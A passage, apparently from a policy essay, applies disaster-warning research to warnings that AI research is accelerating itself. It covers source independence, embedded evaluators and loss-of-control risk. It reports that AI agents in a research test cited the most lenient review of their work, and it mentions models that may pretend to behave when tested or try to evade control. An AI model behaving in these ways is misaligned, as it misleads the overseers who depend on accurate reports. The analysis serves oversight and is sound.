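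Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three students with no actors. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, at least one person would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only three of the eight. Students who had kept quiet said later that they had thought the smoke was steam, smog or something else harmless. They had apparently misled one another, because each saw that the other two looked calm and concluded that there was no emergency.

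The samples were small, and the students did not know each other well enough to admit easily that they were worried. Friends or colleagues might behave differently. But the experiment suggests that milling can fail when people watch each other without talking, because they may mistake the others' uncertainty for a sign that nothing is wrong. Talking can help them discover that the others are also unsure.

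### The fire-alarm debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. The alarm is useful because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such alarm for AGI. There would be signs, but people could argue about each one, and no event would make it socially acceptable to be alarmed.

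Yudkowsky doubted that experts would know when AGI was close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky reasoned that if someone building the machine could be so wrong, we learn little from other people's impression that a technology is decades away.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubted that fire alarms work mainly by removing embarrassment, since people often ignore them until they have other evidence of a fire. She also noted that societies have acted on slow and disputed threats without any one event that made concern acceptable. In her view, concern can become acceptable gradually, and people can help, for example by practising raising worries that feel slightly embarrassing and by responding kindly when others do the same.

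The Hawaii survey supports Grace's view of how alarms work. The text message was as close to a fire alarm as a government can send, and most respondents still looked for more information. An alarm for AI would probably lead to milling too. Several rivals supported Amodei's call for slower development, which also fits Grace's view that concern can spread gradually. But Yudkowsky was right that the evidence would remain open to argument, as the wide range around METR's estimate for Anthropic shows. More people now say they are worried, but few have had to give up much to act on that worry.

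### Whom officials and developers would ask

No study has tracked how officials or AI developers check a takeoff warning, so the table is inferred from the disaster research and the invented October case. The last column matters most because several sources that seem separate may depend on the same information.

| Who is checking | Whom they could ask | Where that source gets its information |
|---|---|---|
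| Safety lead | The benchmark team | The scores she has already seen, and early results from another model |
| Safety lead | Engineers on other teams | Their own impressions of how much faster they work |
| Safety lead | An embedded evaluator, i.e. an outside assessor working inside the company | The company's data, which the evaluator analyses separately |
| Safety lead | Her counterpart at a rival developer | The rival's own models, if confidentiality rules allow an answer |
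| Adviser | The company's policy staff | The same people who wrote the note |
| Adviser | A colleague in another ministry | The same note |
| Adviser | Newspapers | Usually a company's announcement or METR's published assessment |
| Adviser | A government testing institute | Its own tests of the models it can get access to |

Suppose all of them are waiting. The adviser sees that no other ministry has called a meeting, and he may assume that someone better informed has looked into the note and dismissed it. The colleague who forwarded it sees that the adviser has done nothing either. Meanwhile, the safety lead sees rival developers start new training runs on schedule, and a safety lead at one of those rivals, with a similar line on her own screen, sees the first company do the same. Everyone in the smoke-filled room could see the smoke, but confidentiality makes this situation worse by hiding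 what evidence others have.

They can reduce the problem by asking "What have you checked, and what did you find?" instead of "Are you worried?" The adviser's colleague may try to look calm if she is asked whether she is worried, but a question about what she has checked is harder to brush off. If she has checked nothing, the adviser learns that her inaction is no evidence that the note is wrong.

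### Why confirmations must be independent

Probability theory shows how much a second source can add. Let *W* mean that the warning is true, and let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be two reports that support it. The odds that the warning is true, after both reports, are

$$\frac{P(W\mid R_1,R_2)}{P(\text{not }W\mid R_1,R_2)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not }W)}\times\frac{P(R_1\mid W)}{P(R_1\mid \text{not }W)}\times\frac{P(R_2\mid W,R_1)}{P(R_2\mid \text{not }W,R_1)}$$

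The first fraction on the right is the odds before any report. Each of the others measures how much more likely a report is if the warning is true than if it is false. The last fraction also accounts for the report the adviser already has.

Suppose the adviser starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report is four times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. After the note, the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If a scientist then reaches the same conclusion from separate evidence, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the scientist has only read the same note, he would repeat it whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 31%. An adviser who mistakes the repetition for a separate finding will put the probability at 64%, about twice what it should be.

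Many sources are only partly independent. METR did its own analysis of Anthropic's data, so it could catch mistakes in the company's reasoning, but errors in the data might affect both of them. If that made METR's agreement only twice as likely if the warning was true as if it was false, the probability that the warning was true would be 47%. Newspaper articles about METR's assessment would add almost no evidence, however many the adviser read. Even researchers who never speak to each other can share a source of error. Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index for their calculation and METR used Anthropic's version of it, so a flaw in how the index combines benchmarks could distort both results.

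Sending a warning through more channels does not make it more reliable. DeYoung recommends that officials use several channels because people want several cues before they believe a message, and this probably does help when the message is true. But the false missile alert in Hawaii also went out on television and radio, so a resident who got it on her phone and checked the television would have found the same warning there.

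Copies can also introduce errors. Sutton describes an Oklahoma wildfire alert that had the word "EMERGENCY" next to the number 3, which was part of a distance in miles. Someone on the social network X repeated it as a "level 3" emergency. A reader who found both messages might have thought the second confirmed the first and added a detail.

### What outsiders could check in 2026

The adviser needs evidence that does not come from the company. One of the few direct tests of whether AI systems can do AI research appeared that summer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called shadow evaluation. An AI agent works on the main question of a good research paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade its answer. The agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders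 have spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives differ from the data it was trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for specialised computing, and web access. The graders gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which meant rejection.

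The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for fixing one software fault, which the researchers had to do. They ran hundreds of experiments, and both graders found their literature reviews impressive. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing their approach. Both agents also cited the most lenient reviewing tool in their final reports, although the other reviews were much harsher. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

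This evidence is largely independent of the companies' own figures, but it covers only two papers, which cannot represent a whole field. The graders knew that an AI system had written the answers, and they had already chosen their own approaches and helped to write the study. Such bias might explain a narrow rejection, but it is a less convincing explanation for scores this low, especially as the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. The result also dates quickly, since Anthropic had released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, by the end of November.

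One alternative is blind review, in which reviewers do not know who wrote a paper. It avoids that bias but is unreliable. NeurIPS twice had separate committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that reviewers accepted, so an official who heard about one acceptance would need to know how many papers the developer had submitted.

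The rejections do not contradict METR's finding that research at Anthropic had sped up. METR estimated progress on well-specified tasks, and an agent that can run experiments unaided may save researchers a lot of time even if it cannot choose a good question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a measurable score. If most of it is improving a measurable score, their test is weak evidence of how fast a company's research can go.

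METR's best-known public measure, the time horizon, had a different limitation. It is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it could not measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its existing tasks. Similarly, a river gauge that stops at five metres can't show how fast the water is rising above that mark. The limit came at a bad time, because Anthropic's earlier reports had suggested that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, and a longer scale might have helped outsiders judge whether later models continued it.

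### Whether experts would agree on new evidence

Better tests would help only if the people who read them drew similar conclusions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined this problem at a workshop in July 2025, which brought together AI company staff, officials, academics and forecasters. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation would proceed. The report describes four:

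- Explosion. AI takes over more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and any bottlenecks soon give way.
- Fizzle. AI takes over more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the acceleration going, and progress levels off.
- Amdahl's law. This rule from computer science says that the parts of a process that nobody speeds up limit the whole. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research could go at most five times as fast.
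- Expanding pie. Progress may be very fast, but people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so they remain central.

Someone who expects an explosion can read the shadow evaluations as support for that view, since the agents handled all the engineering and a later model might supply the judgement. Someone who believes in Amdahl's law can reply that AI does not speed up judgement. Toner and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier argument about AI systems that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign that the systems lacked general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software tools and thought that better ones would soon fix the problem.

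The earlier calculation shows why such people might not converge. Suppose two scientists both see a 10% chance that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, then read the same report that an AI company has automated a quarter of its research. One thinks the report is four times as likely if the acceleration has begun as if it hasn't, and moves to 31%. The other expects companies to automate the easy quarter of the work whether or not the acceleration will last, so he stays at 10%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but more reports of the same kind would widen the gap between their estimates.

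The adviser could therefore ask each scientist what result would change his mind before asking for his opinion of the note. Some measurements should distinguish between the four models better than others. If researchers at a company keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, that favours the expanding pie. A growing share of automated work with no change in the overall pace would point towards Amdahl's law or a fizzle. Toner and colleagues recommend collecting this kind of information from companies, but warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement. They knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or setting a research strategy, the tasks they ranked as seeming hardest to automate.

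Helen Toner and Steve Newman helped to write both the workshop report and the shadow evaluations, so the two are not wholly separate opinions. But workshop participants who disagreed widely about the likelihood of an intelligence explosion broadly agreed that it was possible and that it justified preparing now. The adviser could use that agreement, because an official who waits for experts to agree on the forecast may wait indefinitely.

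## Which sources are believed

The adviser can't wait for every scientist to agree, and he can't look at the scores himself, so he has to decide whose account of the scores to believe. Residents near a hazard face the same problem when a mayor, a power company and a neighbour tell them different things.

### Expertise, trustworthiness and responsibility

In Lindell and Perry's model, people judge a source by its expertise, its trustworthiness and its responsibility for protection, meaning whether keeping people safe is its job. All three are perceptions, so recipients can rate a source low on each of them even when it is right about a flood.

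The attributes overlap with the bases of social power that the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven described in 1959 to explain why one person does what another wants. Expert power, which comes from a reputation for knowledge, belongs with expertise, as does information power, which Raven added later and which comes from the content of a message, whoever sends it. Legitimate power is an accepted right to give instructions, which is close to responsibility for protection. Referent power comes from wanting to belong with someone or be like them, and is closest to trustworthiness. French and Raven also listed the power to reward and the power to punish. These add little to an evacuation notice, because the sender would have to watch every household to use them, but they matter between governments and AI developers, because a government can fine a developer and a developer can refuse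 to let the government examine its models.

Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, reviewed research on how people respond to warnings about nuclear power plants. They treat the source as part of the message, so a warning should name its sources. They recommend a mix of scientists, reputable organisations and public officials, because people disagree about who is credible. Someone who distrusts the mayor may still believe the Red Cross. By the same reasoning, the adviser would have fewer grounds to dismiss a note signed by the company, a government institute and an outside evaluator, if each had examined the evidence for itself. GovAI's September paper had 22 authors, but signatories with opposed interests would add more credibility than a large number of names.

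A mix of sources helps only while the sources agree. Mileti and Peek report that when official instructions make no sense to people, people follow other sources that make sense to them. People who suspect a source of lying or withholding part of the truth may stop believing it altogether.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had caused the danger and controlled the instruments, and it was also one of the first sources of news. Its statements were reassuring, and when reporters pressed for more, its vice-president, John Herbein, turned hostile. Time magazine quoted him as saying he did not know why the company had to tell them "each and every thing we do".

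Governor Richard Thornburgh doubted the company's reassurances but avoided saying anything that might cause panic. In press reports collected by Dickinson College, apparently from the day after the accident, he said there was "no cause for alarm" and also mentioned conflicting information. Then senior staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, recommended an evacuation based on fragmentary and partly wrong information. Thornburgh asked everyone within ten miles to stay indoors, and later urged pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Existing emergency plans covered only those five miles, and the NRC had required only two.

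Thornburgh could defend each of these statements based on what he knew at the time. But together they were of little use to a family living six miles away, who had heard first that there was no cause for alarm and then that toddlers living a mile down the road should leave.

Many such families left. Mileti and Peek put the number of people who evacuated at more than ten times the number advised to. A telephone survey for the NRC estimated that about 144,000 people left from within 15 miles of the plant. Of the evacuees, 83% cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason. But people gave their reasons afterwards and could give several, so the figure does not show that clear advice would have kept them at home. They might have left anyway, because radiation is frightening and invisible, and most families could stay with relatives for a few days without much difficulty. Few seem to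 have relied on official shelter. Meyer, a reporter for the broadcaster WITF, describes an evacuation centre in a Hershey ice-hockey arena. Thousands of people passed through it over several days, but its medical director had little to do.

The number who left suggests that many residents believed neither the company's reassurance nor the limits of the governor's advice. But people who knew someone working at Metropolitan Edison were less likely to evacuate, according to a study that Mileti and Peek cite. They may have trusted a friend more than a spokesman, or they may have already favored nuclear power.

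Communications improved when Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, arrived at the plant as the only designated source of information, with a line to his headquarters, the governor and the White House. On 2 April he told reporters that early calculations showed a "dramatic decrease" in a gas bubble that people feared might explode. According to a Harrisburg newspaper in Dickinson College's collection, he declined to say that the situation was no longer serious, and he would not say whether residents might still have to leave.

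Mileti and Peek call the need for a single spokesperson a myth, because people want to check one source against another. Denton's success at Three Mile Island is consistent with their view if the harm there came from sources contradicting each other and not from the number of people talking. Denton was also the first source there who was both independent of Metropolitan Edison and on site at the reactor. The company could read the instruments but had an interest in what they showed, while the NRC staff who recommended evacuation were independent but were working from bad information.

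### What a developer's warning is worth

Like Metropolitan Edison, an AI developer that measures its own acceleration has a stake in how listeners react to what it reports. The power company could gain only by keeping people calm, but an AI developer might also gain by alarming them, so listeners have a reason to discount whatever it tells them.

An alarming claim can serve as advertising, because a company that announces that its AI now does much of its research is also telling customers and investors that the product is very good. If the announcement leads to strict regulation, an established company can afford to comply, but a new competitor may not. A reassuring claim protects sales and keeps regulators away. It can also let the company avoid the measures its own safety policy would require if it admitted crossing a threshold.

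An adviser who applied both discounts in full would learn nothing from the party that knows the most. The usual reply is that a warning against the sender's own interest deserves more weight. The method from the last section can test this claim. The adviser again starts at 10%, and the percentages for each sender are invented.

| Sender | Chance of an announcement if AI research is accelerating itself | Chance of an announcement if it is not | Adviser's probability after an announcement | After silence |
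|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 45% | 18% | 2% |
| Loses from alarm | 40% | 5% | 47% | 7% |

The reply is correct but incomplete. An announcement persuades the adviser much more if the company making it stood to lose by it than if the company stood to gain. But as the last column shows, a company with something to lose often keeps quiet when the threat is real, so its silence should reassure him very little.

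It is hard to tell which row applies. When Anthropic stated in its prospectus of 10 November that it had met its own threshold, it exposed itself to awkward questions about its safety policy. But prospective shareholders might read the same statement as good news, and companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors cannot sue them later for hiding one. An outsider could therefore put the statement in any of the three rows. Anthropic's 14-day wait is easier to classify, because the company loses a little research time however people interpret the wait. Amodei's call for slower development involved even less sacrifice until the company acted on it.

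Giving up money to warn others is evidence mainly that a person believes the warning, since he may still have misread the data.

### What researchers inside and outside the companies believed

Sincere people also held different views depending on where they worked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

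Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. In 17 interviews, interviewees worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But many who took the risk seriously also doubted that growth would be explosive. Some technical doubt about this came up in 16 interviews, most often because computing power might be too scarce.

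Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Everyone at a leading company described regular internal discussions of automated AI research, which they said management encouraged. A doctoral student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture.

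One explanation for the divide is that company researchers have better evidence, having watched several rounds of objections fail at first hand. Another is that people who already believe in rapid progress often leave universities to join these companies. Some interviewees added that the companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors. All of these can be true at once, so it is hard to treat either group as neutral. Later evidence gave some support to both groups. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic fits what company researchers expected. The shadow evaluations, in which AI agents did the engineering well and the research badly, fit a distinction that 15 of the 25 interviewees had drawn between carrying out experiments and having good ideas.

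Field and colleagues asked interviewees whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Those who expected secrecy argued that release would help competitors (12 interviews) and use computing power that companies would rather spend on their own research (10). Those who expected release said companies would need revenue and investment (10) or thought governments would step in (7). One researcher at a nonprofit called internal-only use a big risk factor "because there's just less information".

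The paper gives inconsistent figures for how common this expectation was. The abstract reports 17 of 25 people, but the main text reports half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly, with another fifth expecting public release. The lower figure is safer because it leaves out people whose position was unclear. The abstract also reports that almost all participants favoured transparency, while the main text identifies five who clearly preferred it to fixed limits on what companies may do. Both statements can be right, since people can want transparency and fixed limits together.

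The interviews by Field and colleagues are better evidence of why informed people disagree than of how many hold each view. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, some of whom came through the interviewers' contacts. One author developed the categories alone, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, sorted the answers used in the main charts. The interviews took place a year before the events of autumn 2026.

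### Departing staff and other outsiders

A researcher who quits an AI company to warn the public has seen some of the evidence and no longer has to please the employer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before he fully owned the shares the company had promised him. If he gave up a significant sum, people have more reason to believe him.

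His departure is strong evidence that he believed his warning, but weaker evidence that something had changed inside the company. Leading AI companies attract people who already think AI may be very dangerous. If one employee in a thousand left each year for that reason, a company with several thousand staff would produce a few such warnings every year, regardless of what its models could do. Several departures from the same team within a month would be more informative, as would a former employee's account of what he had seen. Confidentiality agreements often prevent former employees from giving such accounts, so the public hears their conclusions without the evidence.

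Staff who stay may also find it risky to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An outsider cannot settle who is right, but the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened.

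The table compares the main sources an official might hear from. Its entries are inferences from the three attributes and the evidence above, because no study appears to have measured how officials rate these sources.

| Source | What it can see | What might bias it | Responsibility for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Everything, including unreleased models | Sales, the share price and the prospect of regulation | Some, under their own safety policy, alongside duties to investors |
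| Departing employees | What they saw before leaving, much of it confidential | The beliefs that drew them to the field, or a quarrel with the employer | None, except as a matter of conscience |
| Academics | Published work and released models | A culture that rewards criticism and punishes speculation | Little |
| Government institutes | Models that companies let them test | Pressure to agree with ministers, and fear of losing access | The most, since they work for the public |
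| Independent evaluators | Whatever their agreement with the company allows | Fear of losing access, and in some cases fees | Whatever they take on, without legal powers |

Government institutes look strongest on responsibility and may be weak on everything else. The regulator at Three Mile Island had legal authority over the plant and still recommended an evacuation based on bad information. An institute that can test only what a company hands over would probably do no better. A government body may also have interests of its own. According to CNBC, President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", so an American institute that found they were policing themselves poorly would be contradicting him.

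### Embedded evaluators

The obvious remedy is to put someone like Denton inside the company. On 12 September Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. At the end of the month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a voluntary White House document agreeing to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

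Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator showed how hard it is to arrange independence. It named the consulting firm Accenture, which it would pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture's staff may do honest work, but the joint business group would give a minister reason to doubt a favourable report from them.

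The agreement with METR went further. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages these conversations. METR can publish its own assessments without Anthropic being able to veto them, but Anthropic can require it to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

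METR was then the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers. Organisations on the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. An official who reads that "outside experts" have checked a model therefore needs to know which tier those experts were on.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access depends on what each assessment needs and can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the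 information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi argues that these terms fall short of what Altman promised, but praises the choice of organisations and hopes the pilot will lead to more. The criticism seems fair, since access for a defined task gives evaluators less freedom than an employee has to follow up something odd overheard at lunch. The terms also leave a gap for takeoff warnings. OpenAI said the initial assessments would concentrate on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards, so they may reveal a good deal about whether its models try to evade control but not how fast they are speeding up its research.

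| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk teams | What the agreed assessment requires |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff say |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely unfavourable findings |
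| Right to comment on redactions | Yes | Yes |

By the end of November, each company had completed part of the promised step, and Anthropic had gone further. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic's arrangement had changed anything, because METR's staff had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year, and much of the work for the assessment of 5 November began before the October announcement. Five days after that assessment, Anthropic admitted that it had met its threshold. The timing suggests that METR's view influenced the company, although Anthropic may have been reaching the same conclusion on its own.

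According to Infobae, Anthropic has set four conditions for evaluators of leading models: expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These cover two of the three attributes from disaster research quite well. Expertise includes being able to tell when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to behave. The science of testing is a weakness here. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, said it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings that produced them. This problem probably affects predictions of how a model will behave more than estimates of how fast a company's research is moving, which also draw on records of computing power and staff.

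An evaluator's trustworthiness depends on who pays it and on what happens after it reports bad news. An evaluator paid by the company has a conflict of interest. One that raises its own funds still needs the company to grant it access again the next year, and the company can refuse without giving a reason. A longer agreement that the company could not end because of a finding would help, as would funding from a source that none of the companies controls. CNBC reports that nobody had settled how to pay for such work. Public comment on redactions also helps, but it does not let the adviser check what the company removed.

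The four conditions do not include responsibility for protection. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank examiner who finds a serious problem reports to a regulator that can order the bank to fix it, while METR is a nonprofit without that power. It can publish its findings, but everyone else then begins to look for confirmation. Denton could phone the governor and the White House from the plant. The closest equivalent for AI would be an evaluator with the company's advance written permission to brief the adviser's ministry directly and confidentially on the evidence left out of the public version.

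## What a warning must say to be acted on

An evaluator's note could be useless even if the adviser trusts her. If she writes only that progress may have doubled, he does not know what harm to expect, whom it would affect, when it would come or what his minister should do. Each missing answer gives him a reason to call someone else. Researchers have identified what people try to find out after a warning, and have tested what happens when the sender tells them.

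### Five topics and five qualities

In 1990 Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen identified five topics that make people more likely to take protective action if a warning covers them. Sutton, Vos and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages*, and Sutton, Fischer and Wood, in *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, define them in similar ways. Each topic answers a question that people would otherwise have to take elsewhere:

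- Source: "Who is telling me this?" People respond better to familiar official organisations than to senders they have never heard of.
- Hazard: "What is happening, and what could it do?" A family that hears only that the river is rising still has to find out whether to expect a wet cellar or a flooded bedroom.
- Location: "Does this affect me?" A good warning also tells people outside the danger area that they are safe.
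- Time: "How long do I have?" The sender should give a time to start, a time to finish and a time for the next update.
- Guidance: "What should I do, and will it work?" People need to know how to carry out the action and why it would reduce the harm.

In a warning of self-accelerating AI research, "location" could mean which companies' research is speeding up and which people or institutions would feel the effects first, because such research has no equivalent of a flood zone.

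Mileti and Sorensen also listed five qualities of style. A warning should be clear and specific, so that people don't have to ask what a term means, or how much, which street or what time. It should be accurate, meaning up to date and complete, so that they don't have to look for errors or omissions. The sender should sound certain, because people who hear hesitation may wonder whether he believes his own warning. The warning should also be consistent, both within itself and with what other senders are telling people, so that nobody has to find out which version is right.

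A warning that leaves out a topic can frighten people without helping them. Sutton and a colleague asked focus groups to read a tsunami message that forecasters had sent to northern California in 2011. Participants could not tell whether the wave threatened them, and several became extremely anxious. Those who were afraid said they would need to look for more information.

Warnings often leave out guidance on what to do. The US National Weather Service's automatic tornado posts on Twitter, for example, named the places at risk and the likely damage but did not explain how to respond. Sutton and colleagues showed 273 university students versions with and without guidance. Students who saw the guidance understood the message better and found it easier to decide what to do. They were also more confident that they could carry out the advice and that it would keep them safe. The researchers think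 guidance is especially useful to people who face an unfamiliar hazard, and self-accelerating AI research is among the hazards least familiar to a ministry. The finding may therefore apply to officials too, although a minister's adviser is in a very different position from a student reading about a tornado.

### Longer messages and the urge to check

In 2014, an emergency alert on an American mobile phone could hold only 90 characters. *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, compared alerts of that length with messages of 140 and 1,380 characters. All were first alerts about threats roughly an hour away. The researchers ran eight experiments, seven focus groups and 50 interviews in which people thought aloud as they read. They also surveyed residents of Boulder, Colorado,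 about a severe flood there.

In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018) gave people messages with different amounts of information. They measured how well people understood and believed each message, whether they felt at risk, whether they could decide what to do, and how much they intended to look for confirmation (milling). People who received longer messages were less inclined to look for confirmation.

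Wood and colleagues conclude that longer messages shorten the delay before people respond. That goes beyond their evidence, because they measured what people said they would do after reading an invented alert, when they had no frightened relatives to call and no floodwater approaching. The experiments therefore show that longer messages probably shorten the delay, but not by how much.

The content of the extra characters seems to matter more than their number. In the 2014 tests, guidance and information about the hazard helped people interpret a message more than location, time or source did, and also reduced milling. Bean and colleagues say the core of a warning is what people should do, why, and by when. They also found that short messages could not overcome what people already believed about a hazard, whereas the 1,380-character messages worked in much the same way for every hazard they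 tested. This may matter for AI because officials' existing beliefs about an intelligence explosion could come from any source, including films.

The order of the topics mattered less. For 90-character alerts, an order of source, guidance, hazard, location and time had only a statistically weak advantage over the one then in use. For the longest messages, the best order seemed to be source, hazard, guidance, location and time.

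In the Boulder survey, which asked about a real flood, about a third of people had been checking local media before the first phone alert, and almost half were doing so within 15 minutes of it. More than a quarter of those who received an alert did not think it was meant for them, probably because the phrase "in this area" left it unclear where the danger stopped. People whose alerts included a link began checking the media and avoiding flooded areas sooner. They still looked for confirmation, but they seem to have found it faster. A company could likewise help the adviser find confirmation faster by telling him which outsider has seen the scores and how to reach her.

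The longest test message was 1,380 characters, or roughly 230 words. That was enough to cover all five topics, and people could still read it in a minute or two. A much longer document can also cover all five, but a busy official may have to search it for the one that concerns him. These results therefore don't show that a 60-page report makes a better warning than a two-page note.

### Three takeoff warnings

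In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Claude was weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's idea better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' ideas were better only about 20% of the time.

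Anthropic described three possible futures. Progress might stall, which it thought unlikely. AI might do most of the research while people set the direction, which it thought the evidence pointed to. Or AI systems might build their own successors, and small flaws could compound from one model to the next until people lost control. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, and expected to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did. It added that a credible pause would need a trigger, a condition for lifting it and someone to adjudicate, but it proposed none of these. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that the company did not answer questions about how a slowdown or pause would work.

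The second warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a short letter dated 28 July. Its 1,171 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories saw a real risk that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and rules countries would need to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

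GovAI published the third on 28 September. It predicts that AI systems will automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. It warns of dangers including AI-enabled pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and international conflict. It recommends that policymakers learn more about how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. The summary lists about a dozen measures, from a speed limit on AI progress to emergency plans for a loss of control.

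The ratings in this table are a judgement based on the five topics.

| Topic | Anthropic, June | *Pacing the Frontier*, July | GovAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Clear. A company and two named authors. | Clear. More than a thousand employees, many of them senior. | Clear. A research organisation and at least a dozen named authors. |
| Hazard | Mostly clear. Measured speed-ups, with loss of control as the worst outcome. | Vague. AI could outrun understanding and control. | Clear. Several specific kinds of harm. |
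| Location | Vague. Detailed about Anthropic, but otherwise about "society". | Vague. "Industry, government, and society at large". | Partly clear. Addressed to heads of government and other policymakers, but does not show who would be affected first. |
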